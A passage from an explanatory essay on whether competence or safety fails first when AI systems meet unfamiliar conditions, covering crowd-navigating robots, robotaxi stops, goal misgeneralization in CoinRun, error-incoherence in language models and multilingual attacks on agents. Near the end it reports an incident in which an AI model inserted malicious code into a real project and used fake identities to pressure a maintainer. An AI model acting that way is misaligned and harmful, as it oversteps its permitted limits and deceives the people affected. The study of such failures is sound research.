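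One cause is that uncertainty grows with time. Suppose a robot measures a pedestrian's position exactly, but its estimate of the person's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in each direction. The predicted position then has a standard deviation of 0.3 m after one second and 1.5 m after five. To stay two standard deviations away from the five-second prediction, the robot has to avoid a circle with a radius of 3 m, which covers about 28 square metres. The circles for a few people can fill a room, even though each person will occupy only a small part of it.

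Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can get stuck in a crowd even if it predicts each person's path perfectly. If a row of people walks toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the robot assumes they won't change their paths, it has to go around the whole row, which may be impossible in a narrow space. People get through such crowds because others make room for them.

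His planner therefore predicts the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each path and then makes combinations in which two of them come close less likely:

$$p(\text{all paths}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p(\text{path}_i)\;\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\Big(1-\alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)/2h^2}\Big)$$

Here $d_{ij}(\tau)$ is the distance between i and j at time τ, h sets how much space they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they keep it. With α at 0.99, a combination of paths in which two meet at one moment becomes 100 times less likely. The robot finds the most likely combination and follows its own path in it. Since the people's paths can bend too, two people in that combination may step slightly apart to let the robot through.

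### A robot in a sun hat

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot about the size of a human torso had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd while overhead cameras tracked the people. The team completed 488 runs over about three months.

A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress toward avoiding the other, at which point an operator stopped the robot. The noncooperative planner predicted each person separately. The two cooperative planners used the joint model, and one of them also accounted for the several places a person might be heading, such as the pizza counter. The table groups the counts of unsafe runs by approximate crowd density, in people per square metre.

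| Crowd density | Noncooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative, several goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 29 of 68 (43%) | 7 of 65 (11%) | 10 of 87 (11%) |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | 36 of 42 (86%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Above 0.8 | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| All runs | 80 of 126 (63%) | 25 of 89 (28%) | 21 of 108 (19%) |

Trautman and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better cooperative one. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the noncooperative planner did more of its runs in dense crowds. Based on its rates at each density, the better cooperative planner would have been unsafe in about 32 percent of its runs if it had faced the same mix of densities. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63 percent, still about twice as many. Above 0.8 people per square metre,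 where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, none of the planners was safe.

The noncooperative planner failed largely because of its caution. It couldn't find a safe path through the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls, where the robot's steering wasn't precise enough to avoid collisions. Detours caused by the freezing robot problem can be more dangerous than driving into the crowd and letting people react.

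A fourth, reactive planner could only drive straight ahead at up to 0.3 m/s, and slowed or stopped whenever a collision looked too likely. It was always safe, but it moved extremely slowly in dense crowds, and above 0.55 people per square metre it didn't move until the crowd thinned out.

This comes unusually close to the gradual sweep that a test of the order of failure needs, with density as the size of the shift. The reactive planner lost its competence at about 0.55 and never lost its safety. The noncooperative planner was already unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities as low as 0.3. The robot and the cafeteria were the same, so the order of failure came from what each planner did when it could find no safe path. (Density is a shift only in a loose sense here, since the planners' models of human movement came from data on the same kind of crowd.)

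The cooperative planner also let people see that the robot was trying to get through, because the robot turned on the spot to look for a gap when its way was blocked. A completely still robot is hard to read, since it may be waiting for people or switched off. However, a robot that relies on people to make room may run into someone who is looking at a phone, and Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their model presumably doesn't describe human behavior correctly.

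Waiting doesn't always reduce a robot's uncertainty. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that a dense crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out where it is. A robot standing still in the crowd may have to move, or at least turn its camera, before it can find its position again.

### When a stop is safe

The reactive robot could stop safely because nothing in the cafeteria was likely to hit it and the lunch crowd could walk around it. It was also stable at rest, unlike a bipedal robot. A car that stops on a motorway is likely to be hit by fast traffic from behind, even if it stops perfectly.

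A stop also has to be harmless to anyone who depends on the machine moving or acting. An ambulance crew behind a stalled robotaxi needs it to move, much as a diabetic patient needs a controller to keep giving insulin, whereas the woman under the Cruise car needed it to stay still. The software needs information about these people to choose correctly, and they are easy to miss because they may be behind the car, under it or several streets away.

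The length of the stop matters as well. Let p be the chance that a car crashes if it crosses without asking, H the harm of that crash, and b the harm that the stopped car does to others per minute. Asking first is worthwhile only if the wait T satisfies

$$T < \frac{pH}{b}$$

If driving on carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, a crash does 50,000 units of harm, and blocking the road does 1 unit of harm a minute, stopping to avoid the crash is worthwhile for up to five minutes. A typical wait of a few seconds is well within that limit. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the blockage might do 100 times as much harm per minute, which reduces the limit to three seconds. A car without information about the length of the queue or what is behind it can't make this comparison.

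Finally, only a few machines should stop at the same time. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, and each has a 1 percent chance of being blocked by a stopped car. If the stops are independent, both lanes are blocked 0.01 percent of the time. If the chance for each lane rises to 20 percent, both are blocked 4 percent of the time, so 20 times as many blocked lanes close the street 400 times as often. A shared cause such as a blackout closes the street even more often, because the stops are no longer independent.

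Testing one vehicle at a time can't reveal this problem. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, cut the cars' connection to their remote operators and fill the streets with ambulances, all within a few minutes.

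## Agents that stay capable while their aim or restraint fails

The asymmetry claim predicts an agent that keeps working skillfully but toward the wrong goal, or without the limits its designers wanted. This is nearly the opposite of a stalled robotaxi, which has stopped doing its job. The best-known experimental example of such an agent comes from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

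CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and tries to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any.

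They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and ran the agents without further training. The agents still jumped and dodged their way to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. During training, going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward did not teach the agents to distinguish between them.

In another test, the researchers replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward each situation will lead to. Its estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. So in place of the coin, the agent had learned to go right and the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

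An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often when it was visible, so it may have attracted them slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and the agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

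In the coin game, a little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, or about 2,000 of them, made the agents much better at going for it. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level. Variety helped less in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until training varied the cheese's position over quite a large area around it.

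The fix is easy, but designers must first know that the coin's position matters. Domain randomization had the same weakness in the simulated robots.

### A failure of aim without a broken constraint

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent in an unfamiliar setting still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. They contrast this with capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

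To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum is the probability of the path if the system was pursuing one of many possible goals R. The right-hand sum is the probability of the path if the system was following one of many fixed rules d, such as "turn left at a wall". The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If reward is low but the left-hand sum is larger on average than the right-hand sum, the failure is goal misgeneralization.

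The researchers checked this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that headed reliably for the wrong square was more than 99.9 percent likely to be goal-directed, while one that mostly wandered at random was about 7 percent likely to be. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so for CoinRun they proposed a plausible goal and tested it against the agent's behavior.

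Unlike the Go1, which exceeded an explicit joint limit while walking normally, the CoinRun agents had no cost or budget. Their return drops when the coin moves, since the coin is the only source of reward. Suppose the designers had also set a cost of 1 for touching an enemy. An agent that still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level would incur about as much cost as before. A chart of return and cost would then show a competence-first failure, even though the agent was still visibly skilled at the game.

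CoinRun therefore supports Soares's version of the asymmetry claim, which is about a system's goals. It isn't evidence about whether an agent that has learned to stay within a cost limit will keep doing so.

The choice of shift also limits what the experiment can show about the order of failure. Moving the coin left the enemies, obstacles and physics unchanged, so the game demanded no more agility than before. Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck, but only in the training environments, where the coin was usually in its normal place. To test whether an agent's agility or its aim fails first, an experiment would have to make the jumps harder as well as move the coin.

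### One agent with two kinds of failure

Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that came closer to such a test. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order in a 3D world full of obstacles, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

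When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced its partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent competently followed it around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. The agent received its own past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. It scored far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

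As with the cart whose brakes or top speed could change, one policy failed in two ways depending on what was different. Flipping the view made the agent incompetent but did no further harm. The result with the misleading partner was so bad because the agent could still navigate.

Even here, return and cost would not show the pattern that the asymmetry claim predicts. If correct visits count as return and wrong visits as cost, return collapses while cost rises, which is joint failure. Neither metric measures the skill that survives, which is finding a way around obstacles.

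### What the demonstrations leave open

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be weak. Every example in the review came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, and some involved very crude differences between training and testing. (Hadshar's illustration confuses CoinRun with the cheese maze, but the criticism applies to both.) The agent that followed its partner is a partial exception, because another team had built it to study learning from others and nobody had designed it to misbehave. Even so, someone had to build an anti-expert to expose its habit of following.

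Hadshar also points out that researchers can observe only what a system does, which makes a wrong goal hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Shah and colleagues list this as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the program has learned to detect rulers. Hadshar uses the same classifier to argue that a wrong goal often causes incompetence, because a program that looks for rulers will be bad at finding tumors. Both descriptions fit the same errors, but Hadshar's would be more useful to a hospital, which wants to find tumors.

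Hadshar adds that if wrong goals usually make systems bad at their jobs, developers are unlikely to deploy the worst systems. This is reassuring only if developers test beforehand for the shift that would expose a wrong goal. The original CoinRun agent would have passed any test with the coin at the end of the level.

The bigger problem is selection. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. Suppose a fraction q of all possible shifts produce capable misbehavior, and researchers try n of them, looking for one that works. Their chance of finding at least one is

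$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 100 attempts, the chance of finding at least one example is 87 percent if q is 2 percent, and almost 100 percent if q is 20 percent. A published example is therefore nearly as likely if the problem is rare as if it is ten times as common. It proves that capable misbehavior can happen, which was worth proving in 2022, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

Shah and colleagues suggest a better approach, which is to vary the features that stayed fixed in training and count how many of these changes lead to goal misgeneralization at test time. If such a study also counted the changes that simply made the agent incompetent, it would directly test the asymmetry claim.

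### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Language models allow a test that depends less on hand-picked examples, because researchers can give a model the same question many times. A model with a wrong aim should go wrong in the same way each time, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right. A model that is losing its grip on the task should give scattered answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to split each model's error into two parts:

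$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The sums are over all questions i. Error-incoherence is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is erratic.

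The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety.

The software repairs are the simplest example of how the measure works. Each repair has to pass a set of automatic tests, and it scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails. If the model's code passes a particular test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals p, the pass rate.

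| Pass rate | Error | Consistent part | Erratic part | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The measure is more informative over many tests, where it can distinguish between models with the same average score. A model that always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has one of 0.5.

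The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors were, on every task and for every frontier model. Difficulty could explain some of this, since models usually reason longer about harder questions. But when Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

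The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, but that trend was noisy. Some of the trend may come from how error-incoherence is calculated, since in the table it rises as a model improves. The table doesn't apply exactly, because the size comparison used multiple-choice questions and a different formula. The calculation doesn't explain the difference between shorter and longer reasoning well, because accuracy hardly changed there.

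In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably, roughly the reverse of the asymmetry claim. However, this training had only one possible goal, whereas CoinRun's had at least two that earned the same reward. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error would become the main kind of error in capable models if designers specified the training objective badly.

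These results are the best evidence against the idea that models mainly fail by competently pursuing the wrong aim, but they don't establish whether competence or safety fails first. Harder questions aren't necessarily a distribution shift, and consistent errors don't necessarily come from a wrong aim. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry, for example, is probably misinformed.

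Erratic behavior can also be dangerous because, unlike a model that abstains, an erratic agent still acts, and some of its actions may be irreversible. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging can't undo an irreversible action, such as deleting someone's files.

### Agents that receive instructions in other languages

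A change of language is a clear observation shift for an agent built mainly around English. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, translated the instructions for four agent benchmarks into 11 languages and left the agents' tools and documents in their original form. Two of the benchmarks changed a lot:

| Measure | English | Average of 11 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on everyday assistant tasks | 47.4% | 35.8% |
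| Successful attacks on the agent | 32.7% | 47.3% |

Accuracy in mathematics fell by only 0.1 points and success in software repair by 1.3 points, probably because those tasks consist largely of formulas and code. The original tests used different models for different benchmarks. When Hofman and colleagues repeated all the tests with GPT-5-mini, accuracy on the assistant tasks fell by 10 points and attack success rose by 14.6 points.

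Competence and security got worse together, and which one fell more depends on whether security is measured by the attacks that succeeded or the attacks that the agents resisted. Relative to English, correct answers fell by 24 percent and successful attacks rose by 45 percent, which makes the loss of security look larger. But the share of attacks resisted fell from 67.3 to 52.7 percent, a drop of 22 percent, which is slightly smaller than the drop in correct answers. The agents also let through almost a third of the attacks in English, so they would have exceeded any strict limit on successful attacks before the shift.

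Translating the instructions back into English before the agent saw them raised accuracy to 42 percent and lowered attack success to 40.4 percent. This recovered about half of each loss, which is consistent with trouble with the language causing much of both.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The runs weren't fully independent,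 because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In October, AISI (2026) published an analysis of what had gone wrong with Mythos 5's alignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation for the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

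The model was clearly still capable but lacked restraint, as the asymmetry claim predicts. However, the count of 9 in 43 comes from one exercise under unusual conditions, and there is no comparable rate for tasks that resemble the model's training. If Mythos 5 would attack just as often on familiar tasks, then training never made its restraint reliable, and distribution shift did not cause the failure.
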